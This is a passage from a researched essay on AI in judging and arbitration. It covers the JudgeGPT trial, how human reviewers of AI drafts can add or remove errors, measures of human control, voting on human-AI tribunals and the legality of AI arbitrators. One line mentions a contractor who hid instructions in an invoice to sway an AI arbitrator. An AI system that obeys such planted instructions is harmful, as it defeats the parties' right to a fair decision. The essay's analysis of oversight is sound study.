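In the largest experiment with a language model, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to one of three groups. The first received an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. In a district with median exposure, where about 20% of judges had both JudgeGPT and the training in how to use it, the courts resolved 6.3% more cases. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases did not rise and may have fallen slightly.

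That is encouraging, but an appeal rate is a weak test of how well judges review a machine's work. A litigant who doesn't know that a judge relied on a faulty summary has no particular reason to appeal, and it will take years to see how often higher courts reverse these judgments. The researchers also had a language model compare opinions that judges wrote before and after the trial began, and they checked its ratings against those of two Pakistani lawyers. The model, which did not check the opinions against the evidence, rated the later opinion better about 59% of the time for judges with the assistant and specific training, and 42% for judges without the assistant.

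The trial also suggests that training can change which tasks judges give the assistant. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that in only about a fifth of requests, judges asked JudgeGPT to evaluate a decision or draft reasoning on its own. Training made judges more likely to decide the case themselves and use the assistant to write up their reasons. A judge who decides first can compare the draft with her own view.

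### When a reviewer makes drafts better or worse

The students in Los Angeles corrected some of the machine's errors but also made some of its correct answers wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system produces 100 draft awards, of which 10 are wrong. An active reviewer corrects 4 of the 10 but introduces errors into 2% of the 90 correct ones, which leaves about 8 wrong awards. A passive reviewer corrects one and introduces no errors, which leaves 9.

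| | Active reviewer | Passive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts left uncorrected | 6 | 9 |
| Good drafts spoiled | 1.8 | 0 |
| Wrong awards signed | 7.8 | 9 |
| Drafts changed | 5.8 | 1 |

The active reviewer leaves fewer errors, but both sign 100 awards and all the signatures look alike.

More generally, let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer corrects and *s* the share of good drafts that she spoils. The share of wrong awards is then *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*. Review reduces errors only if she corrects more drafts than she spoils, which is when *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*. In the example, the active reviewer could spoil up to 4.4% of the good drafts before the parties would be better off without her.

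This margin shrinks as the machine improves. Suppose a new version gets only 2 drafts in 100 wrong, and the active reviewer keeps her habits. She still misses 60% of the wrong drafts, which leaves 1.2 errors, and spoils 2% of the 98 good ones, which adds 1.96. The total is about 3.2 wrong awards, compared with 2 if nobody had reviewed the drafts. With a very accurate system, a reviewer needs to be more certain before changing anything, and an institution that never measures *c* and *s* won't know when review has begun to add more errors than it removes.

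The calculation assumes that someone can tell which awards are wrong, but two good arbitrators may disagree on a question like waiver. It also counts every error equally, although a reviewer who misses three small mistakes in costs and catches one award against the wrong party has probably done her job well. Someone who shares Meliniotis's view of authorship would want the human reviewer even if she made the results slightly less accurate. That is a reason to have a person decide, but it doesn't support the claim that human review protects the parties from mistakes.

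### Measuring control

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, write that human authority is effective only if human choices "truly shape the ultimate outcome". An institution could test this by changing the draft and keeping everything else the same. Suppose it gives 20 arbitrators the drywall file with a draft award of $25,000, and another 20 the same file with a draft award of $45,000, each with plausible reasons. If the arbitrators control the result, the two groups' average awards should be about the same. If the averages were, say, $31,000 and $41,000, half of the $20,000 difference between the drafts would remain after review.

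Such an experiment measures anchoring directly, but it requires 40 arbitrators and covers only one dispute. Ordinary cases or smaller tests can also provide evidence of control.

| Evidence of control | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A provisional view, recorded before the arbitrator sees the draft | Enough reading to form a view, and a short note | The note is too vague to compare with the award, or she has already read the machine's summary |
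| Direct reading of the key evidence | Hours of reading, unless the file is small | She opens a document without reading it, or lets the machine choose what is key |
| A record of every change to the draft | Little, since software can save each version, though a losing party may want to use the record in court | She makes cosmetic edits to look busy |
| Override rates, counting how often reviewers change the outcome or the sum | Someone has to sort important changes from trivial ones | The same rate can have opposite causes |
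| Test drafts with planted errors | Experts to write them and arbitrators' time to review them | Reviewers recognise the test, or the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones |

In a single case, the best protection is probably for the reviewer to form a provisional view before reading the draft. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) describes how Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided the case, in areas of law he knows well. An arbitrator who did this would have a note of her own conclusion. If she had written down $30,000 and then signed an award of $45,000, she could ask which argument in the draft had changed her mind. The change may be justified, since a second opinion is sometimes better than the first. The risk is that she becomes attached to her own figure and ignores a draft that is right.

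To save time, an institution could require the note only in a random tenth of cases, chosen after the parties file their submissions. In those cases the arbitrator would read the full record and decide before seeing any machine output. This would show how far her own decisions differ from the drafts, and how often she moves towards a draft after seeing it. Parties in the other nine-tenths of cases would get no direct protection, but the results would show whether they need more.

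Override rates are easy to collect but also easy to misread. The passive reviewer in the example changes one draft in 100. A perfect reviewer would also change one in 100 if the system made only one mistake in those 100 drafts. A low rate can therefore mean either that the tool is good or that the reviewer isn't checking. A high rate doesn't prove good judgement either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they gave weight to aggravating circumstances that it left out. Others did worse and were too ready to jail defendants with an out-of-state address. In Virginia, departures from the sentencing tool's recommendations were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants.

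An institution can plant errors in drafts to learn whether a reviewer approves them because the tool is good or because the reviewer is passive. Some errors should be hard to spot, such as a missing email or a burden of proof placed on the wrong party, since anyone could catch an invented case by looking it up. The test should also include sound drafts, or it will reward a reviewer who changes everything. The drafts should come from closed or fictional disputes, because an error planted in a live one might end up in a signed award.

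Testing an individual arbitrator properly is expensive. If she catches 8 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be between about 19% and 64%. At two hours per draft and $500 an hour, those 20 drafts would cost $20,000 in her time alone. An institution could instead give five flawed drafts to each of 40 arbitrators. This would cost $200,000 and estimate the group's average to within roughly seven points either way, but it would reveal little about any one arbitrator. That is a lot of money for a service that charges $2,500 a case, though an institution could spread it over several years of cases.

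### Applying these measures to the AI Arbitrator

In the American Arbitration Association's process, the arbitrator edits the key issues and comments on the analysis before the system drafts an award, which should reduce anchoring on the final sum. But the association does not list a step where she records her own provisional decision. She also starts from the system's issue summaries, so she may already have accepted their account of what the dispute is about.

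The arbitrator can still read the evidence herself. Under the American Arbitration Association's rules, she and the system consider only what the parties submit, and under the AAA's standards, arbitrators are to review the evidence directly. According to its product page, however, the AI helps with "the initial case review and analysis", which includes finding exhibit 31, so that the arbitrator can focus on the decision. The AAA advertises savings but doesn't publish how long its arbitrators spend on the exhibits, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the saving comes from reading less.

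The product page also advertises "100% Human Judgment", meaning that a human arbitrator issues the award. In its October 2025 fact sheet, the American Arbitration Association claimed that an expert arbitrator validates the entire AI-led analysis. Both statements describe the arbitrator's role, and both would be true of either an active or a passive reviewer. The wording of the rules also fits both. Under the association's November 2025 version, the parties consented to a human arbitrator "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" the machine's preliminary decision. The February 2026 version added "revising as needed". The arbitrator could already rewrite any part of the draft under the earlier rules, so the new words clarify her power but don't show how often she uses it.

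A losing party never sees the draft and cannot call the arbitrator to testify, so it would struggle to find out what happened in its case. It can ask the AAA for copies of case documents stored on the platform, but the AAA decides which are privileged or confidential. The rules do not specify whether a party can obtain the draft or the history of the arbitrator's edits.

The arbitrator's pay may also affect how closely she reads. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* tells arbitrators that the system increases the speed and volume of cases, which could mean more work for them. The rules do not specify the arbitrator's share of the $2,500 fee or whether it rises with her hours. If it is a flat sum, every extra hour with the exhibits lowers her hourly rate. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many AI agents one expert can oversee before tiredness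 raises the error rate. The equivalent for arbitrators is a caseload limit, which the rules do not include.

The AAA could answer much of this without identifying any party. It could publish how many awards its arbitrators have signed, and the share in which they reversed the draft's outcome, changed the sum or changed only the wording. It could also publish the median time arbitrators spent reading exhibits and the results of a test with planted errors. The platform may already keep records that could supply everything but the test results. The test would need a budget and some willingness to publish a bad result.

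## What changes when AI members hold the majority of a tribunal

On a three-member tribunal, two AI members with a vote each can bind the parties over the objection of the one human member. No institution appears to run such a mixed tribunal, but two proposals come close. Broyde and Mei argue that parties may appoint an AI system as arbitrator if both consent, and the same argument would cover two systems sitting beside a person. In their article for Wolters Kluwer, the three Kleros members who tested language models on Lemon's customer complaints propose tribunals made up entirely of models. Existing voting rules, and tests of how often models agree, give a fair idea of how much control a lone person would keep.

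### Voting rules for a divided tribunal

Many countries have based their arbitration statutes on the Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration, a template from UNCITRAL (2006), the United Nations body for trade law. Under Article 29, a majority of all the tribunal's members makes every decision unless the parties agree otherwise, but the presiding arbitrator may decide questions of procedure alone if the parties or all the members authorise it. Under section 20 of the English Arbitration Act 1996, which covers tribunals with a chairman, the majority decides and the chairman's view prevails if there is no majority, unless the parties agree otherwise. Under the ICC's *2026 Arbitration Rules* (2026), the president of the tribunal makes the award alone if there is no majority.

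Three votes always produce a majority on who wins, but they may not produce one on how much is owed. In the drywall case, the person might value the extra work at $45,000, one AI member at $30,000 and the other at $20,000. Under the Model Law's default, there is no award until two of them agree on a figure, and Trans-Lex's *Decision making by panel of arbitrators* notes that the majority rule does not rule out deadlock. Under the English and ICC rules, the chair's figure stands. If the person chairs, the subcontractor gets $45,000 even though AI members hold two of the three votes. Under the same rules, an AI member that chairs a tribunal with two people can impose its own figure whenever all three differ.

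An AI president with authority over procedure could also refuse to hear the site manager's testimony, which might settle the case before anyone votes. Parties who want a person in control therefore need to agree on who chairs the tribunal as well as how many votes the AI members have.

### Whose vote decides the case

A vote is decisive if changing it would change the outcome. On a tribunal of two people and one AI, the AI's vote is decisive only when the people disagree. If the tribunal instead has one person and two AIs, the person's vote is decisive only when the AIs disagree, so the person's power depends on how often that happens.

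In the Kleros test, the two versions of Claude disagreed in 11 of the 99 complaints. A person sitting with them would have had the decisive vote only in those 11. Pairing models from different makers might not have given that person much more power, and could have given them less. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the consumer in three cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, and Claude Opus 4.8 in five. Depending on how many of these cases overlapped, ChatGPT 5.5 disagreed with Opus 4.7 in 11 to 17 cases and with Opus 4.8 in two to eight.

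In ordinary three-member arbitration, each party often names one arbitrator. If each named an AI, a consumer would presumably pick Opus 4.7 and Lemon would pick ChatGPT 5.5, but the two models agreed in at least 82 cases.

However, the counts overstate what the person would lose. Lemon won most of the cases under every model, and the person might well have ruled for it too. Being in the minority matters only when she disagrees with both AI members, and the Kleros article does not report how often its human jurors would have done so.

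She could also try to change their votes. If both AI members have missed exhibit 31, she can point it out during the deliberations, and a language model may respond as a human colleague would. How much this helps depends on the model. Deliberating would be pointless with one that never changed its position, while one that accepted every objection would in effect make her the sole arbitrator.

### How shared mistakes weaken a majority

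Parties pay for three arbitrators partly because one may catch another's mistake. Suppose the person and both AIs each get 80% of disputes right, and their errors are independent. All three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%.

Now suppose the second AI copies the first in 60% of cases and otherwise decides independently. Each member is still right 80% of the time, but the AIs' errors are now correlated, meaning they tend to occur in the same cases. Both AIs are wrong in 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 4% = 13.6% of cases.

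| Share of all cases | Independent AIs | Second AI copies the first in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is right | 89.6% | 83.8% |
| The AIs split, so the person decides | 32% | 12.8% |
| Both AIs are wrong | 4% | 13.6% |
| The AIs outvote the person when she is right | 3.2% | 10.9% |
| The AIs outvote the person when she is wrong | 12.8% | 14.7% |

The person would be right 80% of the time if she decided alone. Two independent AIs correctly outvote her in 12.8% of cases and wrongly outvote her in 3.2%, a net gain of 9.6 points. With copying, the gain shrinks to 3.8 points. If the second AI always copied the first, there would be no gain, because the first AI would control two votes and decide every case.

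Someone who cares only about accuracy can therefore defend an AI majority even when its errors are correlated, since 83.8% is still better than 80%. Copying lowers the tribunal's accuracy by about six points, but it reduces the human member's control much more, removing 60% of the cases in which her vote is decisive.

More accurate machines strengthen the argument for an AI majority less than one might expect. If each AI were right 90% of the time, with the same copying, a tribunal of one person and two AIs would be right in 92.2% of cases. A tribunal of one such AI and two people who are each right 80% of the time would be right in 92.8%, if all three members' errors were independent. That assumption favors the people, because arbitrators who trained in the same field and discuss the case with each other share mistakes too.

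### How often models fail together

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers think many of these wrong options seemed attractive. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, so the right answer was available but lost the vote on about 14%.

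The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to the panel. Weaker models may have made the panel's vote less accurate, and the researchers could identify the best model only because they had the correct answers, which the parties to a dispute don't have.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that two models often agreed when both were wrong. On one set of questions, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of those that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. The models tested are now old, but that finding gives little reason to expect better ones to make more varied mistakes.

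*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It compared GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four models were wrong on six of them. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident. But one of the comparisons involved only 12 shared mistakes and was not statistically significant. The study supports a modest warning that agreement between two makers' models does not show that they are right, but it is weaker support for any particular error rate.

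In a dispute over who wins, two members who are both wrong vote the same way, so it matters how often they are wrong in the same cases. In a dispute over a sum, it also matters whether they arrive at the same wrong figure. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a measure that covers both. It compares two models' answers over repeated runs and divides the number of pairings in which both give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. In the 80% example, the measure would be about 11% for independent AIs and 52% with copying. An institution could calculate it for any two models on closed disputes before letting them sit together, though experienced arbitrators would first have to agree on the right answers.

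### The case for a large panel of models

The Kleros paper proposes offsetting one model's leanings by adding more models. A human tribunal rarely has more than three members because each one charges by the hour. Models are much cheaper, so a panel could have several, or perhaps dozens. The paper compares this with the popular courts of ancient Athens, where hundreds of citizens chosen by lot heard a case and were harder to manipulate than a single judge. According to the paper, models with different training histories should average out one another's leanings and make the result more legitimate.

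The proposal has advantages. If the institution drew the panel at random for each case, a company could not write the friendliest model into its standard terms. A new version of one model would change only one vote in 15, whereas today it might change every decision. If the members were independent and each was right 80% of the time, a panel of 15 would be right in 99.6% of cases, making it far more accurate than any tribunal the parties to a small dispute could afford.

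The Colombian result shows how far a real panel can fall short of that. The Kleros counts suggest that a panel of ChatGPT and the two versions of Claude, deciding by majority, would have ruled for Lemon's customers in four to seven of the 99 cases. Four consumers won under both versions of Claude, and ChatGPT's three consumer wins could add at most three more. Opus 4.7, which came closer than ChatGPT to the human jurors, ruled for the consumer in 14. Voting cancels opposing leanings, but when most members lean the same way, they outvote those who don't.

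A panel of AI judges can be more likely than a single judge to pick a side when the evidence conflicts. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied AI judges that checked claims against evidence and could answer that the evidence conflicted. On one set of claims, single judges wrongly picked a side in 84.0% of the conflicting cases, and panels did so in 88.7%, because the majority outvoted the judge that had noticed the conflict. The effect did not appear in a second set, so it may depend on the material. In arbitration, the minority judge's doubt could determine whether a party has met its burden of proof.

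The Kleros paper raises the question of whether a large enough panel would make it unnecessary to let parties challenge a model, since errors might average out under the law of large numbers. Only independent errors would average out, so a bias that the models share would remain however many of them vote, and the parties would still need a way to object to it. They would also need to know who maintains the institution's pool of models, a question the paper also raises. Whoever decides which models are eligible has much of the power that companies now have when they choose a single one.

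An institution could use the panel's vote split to decide which cases a person should review, sending on an 8–7 case and letting a 15–0 decision stand. Because models also share confident mistakes, it would need to send a random sample of the unanimous cases too. For Meliniotis, even a perfect panel would fail, because a panel of models, however large, includes nobody who can answer for the award.

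### When counting votes misleads

An AI draft can determine the outcome even when all three members of a tribunal are human. Suppose all three start from the same draft, and each accepts it in 60% of cases without forming a view of their own. If they do so independently, at least two of them accept it in about 65% of cases. In those cases, the draft has a majority before anyone has deliberated. The award looks more reliable than a sole arbitrator's because three people signed it, although two of them may have only adopted the AI's draft.

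Humans also hold every vote on the AI Arbitrator's tribunal. Yet the American Arbitration Association's *Arbitration Intelligence* series describes the future of arbitration as "AI-led and human-guided". Counting votes doesn't measure whether the machine or the person has more effect on the result.

Counting the AI members can also exaggerate their power. If a person may veto any award, two AI votes cannot bind the parties without her consent. She cannot impose her own result either, unless the rules let her decide alone after a veto. Knowing who can impose an award and who can block one is therefore more informative than knowing how many members are machines.

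If one company supplies both AI members of a three-member tribunal, a single update can shift two votes in every case they hear. The company may then control the majority without holding a seat itself.

### People who face agreeing machines

A veto gives a person little control if they defer whenever the machines agree with each other. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people respond to panels of AI advisers in *More Isn't Always Better*. In the main study, 260 participants each made 50 predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend within two years or whether a person earned more than $50,000. For each prediction, they first answered on their own, then read advice from one, three or five AI advisers and gave a final answer. Each adviser was right 70% of the time.

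The cases most relevant to a tribunal are those in which a participant started with the right answer and at least two of the three advisers were wrong. In these cases, participants were much more likely to keep their answer if one adviser agreed with them than if none did.

| Prediction | Kept the right answer when all three advisers opposed it | Kept it when one adviser supported it |
|---|---|---|
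| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Whether someone wanted a second date | 32% | 65% |

Participants were often sensible to defer to unanimous AI advisers, because those advisers were usually right. On the income and dating tasks, participants with three advisers were more accurate than those with one, but five advisers brought no further improvement. Deferring to a reliable panel may therefore improve a person's predictions. However, a human arbitrator is valuable to the parties partly because she can disagree when the AI members are all wrong, and when the study's advisers were all wrong, their agreement persuaded participants to abandon correct answers.

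The study's advisers were simple statistical programs with explanations written by GPT-4o, and its participants were crowdworkers who earned $5.50. An experienced arbitrator whose name goes on the award may resist an AI majority for longer. Tsuchiya and Baba found that participants relied more on their own judgment in the reoffending task, which they attribute to the task's high stakes.

Other experiments have produced mixed results. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), 94 people discussed two social topics with one, three or five AI agents. Groups of agents were more likely than a single agent to change people's opinions, and they made people feel more pressure to agree with the majority. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reviews earlier work with robots. One team found no significant conformity, another found it, and a third found that children conformed while adults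 tended to resist. The paper also describes an experiment in which people's preferences changed more when they watched a robot persuade another agent than when the robot tried to persuade them directly. An arbitrator who watches one AI member persuade the other might likewise take this as evidence for the first member's view, even though both run on the same model.

The simplest protection is for all members to submit their votes and short reasons before seeing each other's. They can still deliberate and change their minds afterwards, but the record will show whether the human member shifted towards the AI members' position and which argument persuaded her.

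### What each remedy would cost

The remedies differ mainly in how much human work they require. The table below uses the earlier example, in which every member is right 80% of the time and the second AI copies the first in 60% of cases. It assumes that people make mistakes independently of one another and that the lone human member votes for the outcome she thinks is right.

| Arrangement | Right awards | Human decisions per 100 cases |
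|---|---|---|
| One person and two AIs, simple majority | 83.8% | 100 |
| Two people and one AI, simple majority | 89.6% | 200 |
| Human chair who must be in the majority, and decides alone if both AIs oppose her | 80% | 100 |
| Human veto, with a second person deciding the blocked cases | 89.6% | 126 |
| AI opinion without a vote | 80% if she ignores it, otherwise depends on how she uses it | 100 |
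| AI majority with an appeal to another person | Depends on who appeals | 100 plus the appeals |

A human majority is the simplest remedy, and it guarantees that machines cannot outvote the people when the people agree. But it doubles the human work, which a $2,500 fee could hardly cover. The guarantee also offers less protection if both people have read the same AI draft first.

Requiring the human chair to be in the majority would give her a veto. In about 26% of cases, both AIs would oppose her and there would be no award. The existing ICC tie-breaker would not help, because it applies only where there is no majority, and here there is one against her. If a new rule let her decide alone in those cases, her decision would prevail in every case, the AI members would be advisers, and accuracy would fall to her own 80%.

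The human member's veto works better when a second person decides the blocked cases without seeing the earlier votes. Accuracy then rises to 89.6%, as high as with three independent members, with about a quarter more human work. The parties would sometimes resent the delay, since more than half of her vetoes would block a correct award. Conformity would also weaken the veto. She would at first recognise 10.9 wrong awards per 100 cases as wrong, but would block only 4.6 of them if she held out against two wrong AIs only as often as participants in the reoffending task held out against three.

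If the AI can give an opinion but not vote, the human is the sole arbitrator and cannot be outvoted. Automation bias can still lead her to adopt the AI's opinion when it is wrong.

Allowing appeals adds no expense when the loser accepts the award, but it does not always reduce errors. A new arbitrator who is right 80% of the time reduces errors only if more than 20% of the awards she reviews are wrong. In the example, 16.2% of all awards are wrong, so appeals help only if losers with good cases appeal noticeably more often than losers with bad ones. A loser with money may appeal despite a weak case, while a subcontractor short of cash may not appeal even with a strong one.

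The ICC already has people examine awards before tribunals sign them. Its Court can require changes of form and draw the tribunal's attention to points of substance, and it can send a draft with a dissenting opinion to a committee of at least seven members. That committee could consider the dissent of a human arbitrator outvoted by AI members. But the Court must respect the tribunal's liberty of decision, so it could not reverse the AI members' votes. This much scrutiny also makes sense only in large cases.

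A cheaper arrangement would drop the second AI. One person and one AI would decide each case separately, and a second person would decide it only if they disagreed. If each were right 80% of the time and erred independently, the final decision would also be right 89.6% of the time, with 132 human decisions per 100 cases. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) supports keeping the first judgements separate. It tested a method in which a person and an AI decide independently and a human approves the final choice. In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, this method was more accurate than giving people AI advice with explanations, except when the people were no better than a coin flip.

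Institutions could compare panels with different mixes of people and AIs on closed files before any party's money depended on them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) offers a method from scientific peer review. Three people and three AI systems had each reviewed the same 53 papers, and the researchers grouped these reviews into three-member panels with zero, one, two or three AIs, averaging over all nine possible combinations for each mixed panel. The method would carry over to arbitration, but the results would not, because reviewers write comments and do not cast binding votes. Having three arbitrators each spend two hours on each of 50 small disputes would cost $150,000 at $500 an hour. Comparing their separate decisions with those of three models would show how often two AIs outvote a person. Experienced arbitrators could then read those files afresh and judge how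 often the person was right.

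## Whether the law allows and enforces a machine's decision

An AI tribunal member's vote is binding only if the law accepts a machine as an arbitrator. Some statutes settle this in one sentence. Many others use the word "arbitrator" without defining it, so the winner may not find out whether the award is enforceable until the loser refuses to pay.

### Who may be an arbitrator

France, the Netherlands and Scotland require arbitrators to be human. Under article 1450 of the French Code of Civil Procedure, only a natural person with full use of his or her rights may act as arbitrator. If the parties name a company, it may only organise the arbitration. Article 1023 of the Dutch code likewise allows natural persons with legal capacity to serve. Rule 3 of the Scottish Arbitration Rules, which form part of a 2010 Act, allows only an individual to act, and the parties cannot contract out of it.

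Under these rules, eligibility depends on status, not skill. In Scotland, a capable 16-year-old may arbitrate a shipbuilding dispute, but an AI system may not, even if it has outperformed every arbitrator in the country. If the parties appointed one person and two AI systems, a Scottish court would find only one eligible arbitrator, and the tribunal could not stand as appointed.

The French rule, article 1450, governs domestic arbitration. Article 1506 lists the domestic provisions that also apply to international cases, and the rule is not on that list. Article 1450 therefore does not directly cover two companies that arbitrate a cross-border sale in Paris. A French court that wanted to refuse an AI award in their case would need another ground, such as public policy.

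The UNCITRAL Model Law does not require an arbitrator to be human, though its drafters plainly had a human in mind. Article 12 requires a "person" approached about a possible appointment to disclose conflicts, and article 31 requires arbitrators to sign the award. The English Arbitration Act 1996 is similar. Section 26 makes an arbitrator's authority personal and ends it at death, and section 24 lets a court remove an arbitrator who is physically or mentally incapable of doing the job.

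Opponents of AI arbitrators can treat this vocabulary as proof that the law requires a person. Supporters can reply that Parliament assumed arbitrators would be human because there was no alternative, and never decided that they must be. Section 1 of the English Act favors the supporters because it lets parties agree how to resolve their disputes, subject only to safeguards necessary in the public interest. A judge would have to decide whether requiring a human arbitrator is one of those safeguards.

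### Resisting an award abroad

Suppose a Canadian supplier wins €2 million from a Spanish company in a London arbitration with an AI as sole arbitrator, then asks a Spanish court to enforce the result under the New York Convention. The Spanish company could first argue that the AI's decision is not an award. The Convention does not define "arbitrator", but Article I covers awards made by arbitrators whom the parties appoint for a case and by "permanent arbitral bodies". The supplier might argue that an institution's AI system is such a body, but this would be a stretch because the drafters had in mind standing bodies staffed by people.

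If the court accepted that there was an award, the company would turn to Article V, which lists the grounds on which a court may refuse enforcement.

| Ground in Article V | When it would help the losing party | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid agreement, V(1)(a) | The law governing the clause makes the appointment of a machine void | Many arbitration laws say nothing about machines |
| Inability to present its case, V(1)(b) | The system never processed a key exhibit, or used material the party never saw | The party must point to a specific failure |
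| Wrong tribunal or procedure, V(1)(d) | The parties chose a person and got a machine | It fails if they chose the machine |
| Annulment where the arbitration took place, V(1)(e) | A court there has already set the award aside | The party has to win that case first |
| Public policy, V(2)(b) | The enforcing court regards a human decider as fundamental | Courts usually read this ground narrowly |

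The parties' consent weakens the objection about the tribunal. Under Article V(1)(d), a court looks first at what the parties agreed, and turns to the law of the place of arbitration only if they agreed nothing. A company that knowingly appointed an AI arbitrator in Amsterdam would therefore have little basis for objecting to the tribunal in Madrid. It could, however, ask a Dutch court to annul the award for breach of article 1023, and then rely on the annulment in Spain.

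Public policy is the least predictable ground, since each country applies its own. Meliniotis's claim that the state should not use force to carry out a decision nobody can answer for is a public policy argument, and judges in different countries may receive it differently. The winner of a €2 million award could therefore collect it from the loser's bank account in one country but get nothing from an account in another.

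### The American dispute over a 1925 statute

The Federal Arbitration Act does not specify who may arbitrate. In *Stranger Disputes*, Szalai (2025) argues that an agreement to use an AI arbitrator, and the resulting award, should bind the parties under the Act even if they agreed before any dispute arose. He relies on the Act's purpose and its emphasis on consent. According to Evans, merchant organisations wanted the Act, and business leaders told Congress in 1924 that they hoped to match the efficient arbitration of European trading centres. A quick and cheap AI procedure would arguably give today's businesses the efficiency those leaders wanted.

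Szalai thinks AI arbitrators are unsuitable for some disputes, including those of consumers and employees, but his legal argument gives little basis for excluding these disputes. If a machine's decision is an award under the Act, it is an award whether the loser is a builder or a phone customer. The Supreme Court has read the Act as protecting standard-form clauses, including in the Concepcions' case. Congress could write an exception, or a court could find a particular clause unconscionable under ordinary contract law, but the Act's purpose of helping merchants does not by itself create an exception.

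Evans separates two questions that Szalai's argument tends to join: whether parties may agree to let a machine resolve their dispute, and whether the result is an award. Parties may validly make such an agreement, as they may agree to flip a coin or consult an astrologer. But in Evans's view the result is not an award, so the winner cannot use the Act's quick route to a court judgment and would have to sue for breach of contract instead. That claim may still succeed, so his conclusion is milder than it first appears.

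Evans's main argument is that "arbitrator" meant a human decision-maker in 1925. In *New Prime v. Oliveira* (2019), the Supreme Court gave terms in the Act the ordinary meaning they had in that year. Evans supports his reading with dictionaries and with section 10, which allows a court to vacate an award for "corruption", "partiality" or "misconduct", among other grounds. In his view, only a human can be guilty of these.

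Every arbitrator in 1925 was human, so usage from that time cannot easily show whether being human was part of the meaning of "arbitrator" or just a fact about the people it described. In *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court accepted that a statute with a fixed meaning can acquire new applications as the world changes. Evans anticipates this point. He writes that people might call a robot a chef because chopping and heating are physical tasks that anyone can measure, but that deciding whether somebody acted reasonably or in good faith takes judgement, which current systems only simulate. That may be right, but it is a claim about what machines can do rather than what the word meant. This is hard to reconcile with his assurance that his case does not depend on philosophical objections or on what AI may later be able to do.

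Section 10 also fits a machine better than he allows. A system cannot take a bribe, but a court may also vacate an award that a party obtained by fraud, which would cover the contractor who hid instructions in an invoice. It may also vacate where the arbitrators refused to hear material evidence or exceeded their powers, and a judge could apply those tests to a system that skipped a party's exhibits or ruled on a claim nobody had submitted. Partiality is harder to apply, since a court would have to decide whether a lopsided training set counts. Evans rejects such equivalents on principle.

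*Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008) gives Evans weaker support. The Supreme Court held that parties cannot add to the Act's grounds for overturning an award, and Evans infers that they cannot enlarge the definition of an arbitrator either. But the case was about how much a court may review, and fixing the grounds of review does not settle who may decide a dispute. The Court also left open routes outside the Act, noting that parties who want a different kind of review may look to state law.

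Evans also relies on the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear authority from Congress before they accept certain far-reaching readings of a statute. The Supreme Court developed it to restrain government agencies, and no agency is involved when two companies appoint a machine as arbitrator. His constitutional argument also draws on a different kind of case. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to see a computer's risk score when sentencing, provided that the judge still made the decision. Evans treats this condition as a minimum that AI arbitration would fail to meet. He concedes in a note that criminal defendants have rights that parties to an arbitration lack. Unlike Eric Loomis, whom a judge sentenced, those parties have also agreed to a decision outside the courts.

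Evans reports that Dimitrios Ioannidis finds nothing in federal law against AI arbitrators and would let the parties decide whether to use them. David Horton agrees with Evans that the Act covers only adjudication by a person, but concludes that each state may then make its own rule, so one state could enforce machine decisions while its neighbour refused. If Szalai is right, the federal Act might override a state law that specifically banned AI arbitration, because the Supreme Court has repeatedly struck down state rules hostile to arbitration.

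### Where assistance becomes replacement

Evans accepts that a machine may draft an award, provided the arbitrator exercises independent judgement over its substance. She must review the draft, have the evidence and expertise to assess it, be free to reject it, and take personal responsibility. He regards the review as cosmetic if she only checks for obvious errors or lacks time to do more. Pressure from the institution to follow the machine's recommendation would also count against her independence.

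Evans treats the AAA's AI Arbitrator as permitted because its arbitrators review the drafts, know the field and are allowed to change anything. This shows that they have formal authority and competence, but not that they have enough time. The service as designed therefore passes Evans's test, but an individual award might fail it if the arbitrator had too little time to review the draft.

For decisions with no human arbitrator, Evans wants Congress to choose. If it allows them, he proposes that the law should:

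- require specific consent after clear disclosure, so that a standard-form clause would not be enough;
- exclude systems that cannot give a traceable explanation of their decisions;
- require tests and continued monitoring for bias, including audits of the training data;
- state who is responsible, dividing duties among developers, institutions and the parties who invoke the system;
- create new grounds of review for malfunctions, systematic bias and processing failures, with power for courts to examine the system itself;
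- perhaps reserve some disputes for people, such as employment discrimination and civil rights claims.

The consent rule would most help the customer who never read the clause. Requiring explanations is of limited use because a language model can write plausible reasons for either side, and those reasons need not reveal what produced the result. A court examining the system would catch more, but an expert's report on a model could easily cost more than the $4,000 invoice in dispute. For small claims, independent testing before the system decides anything would probably protect more people than a right to inspect it afterwards.

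### Three routes through English law

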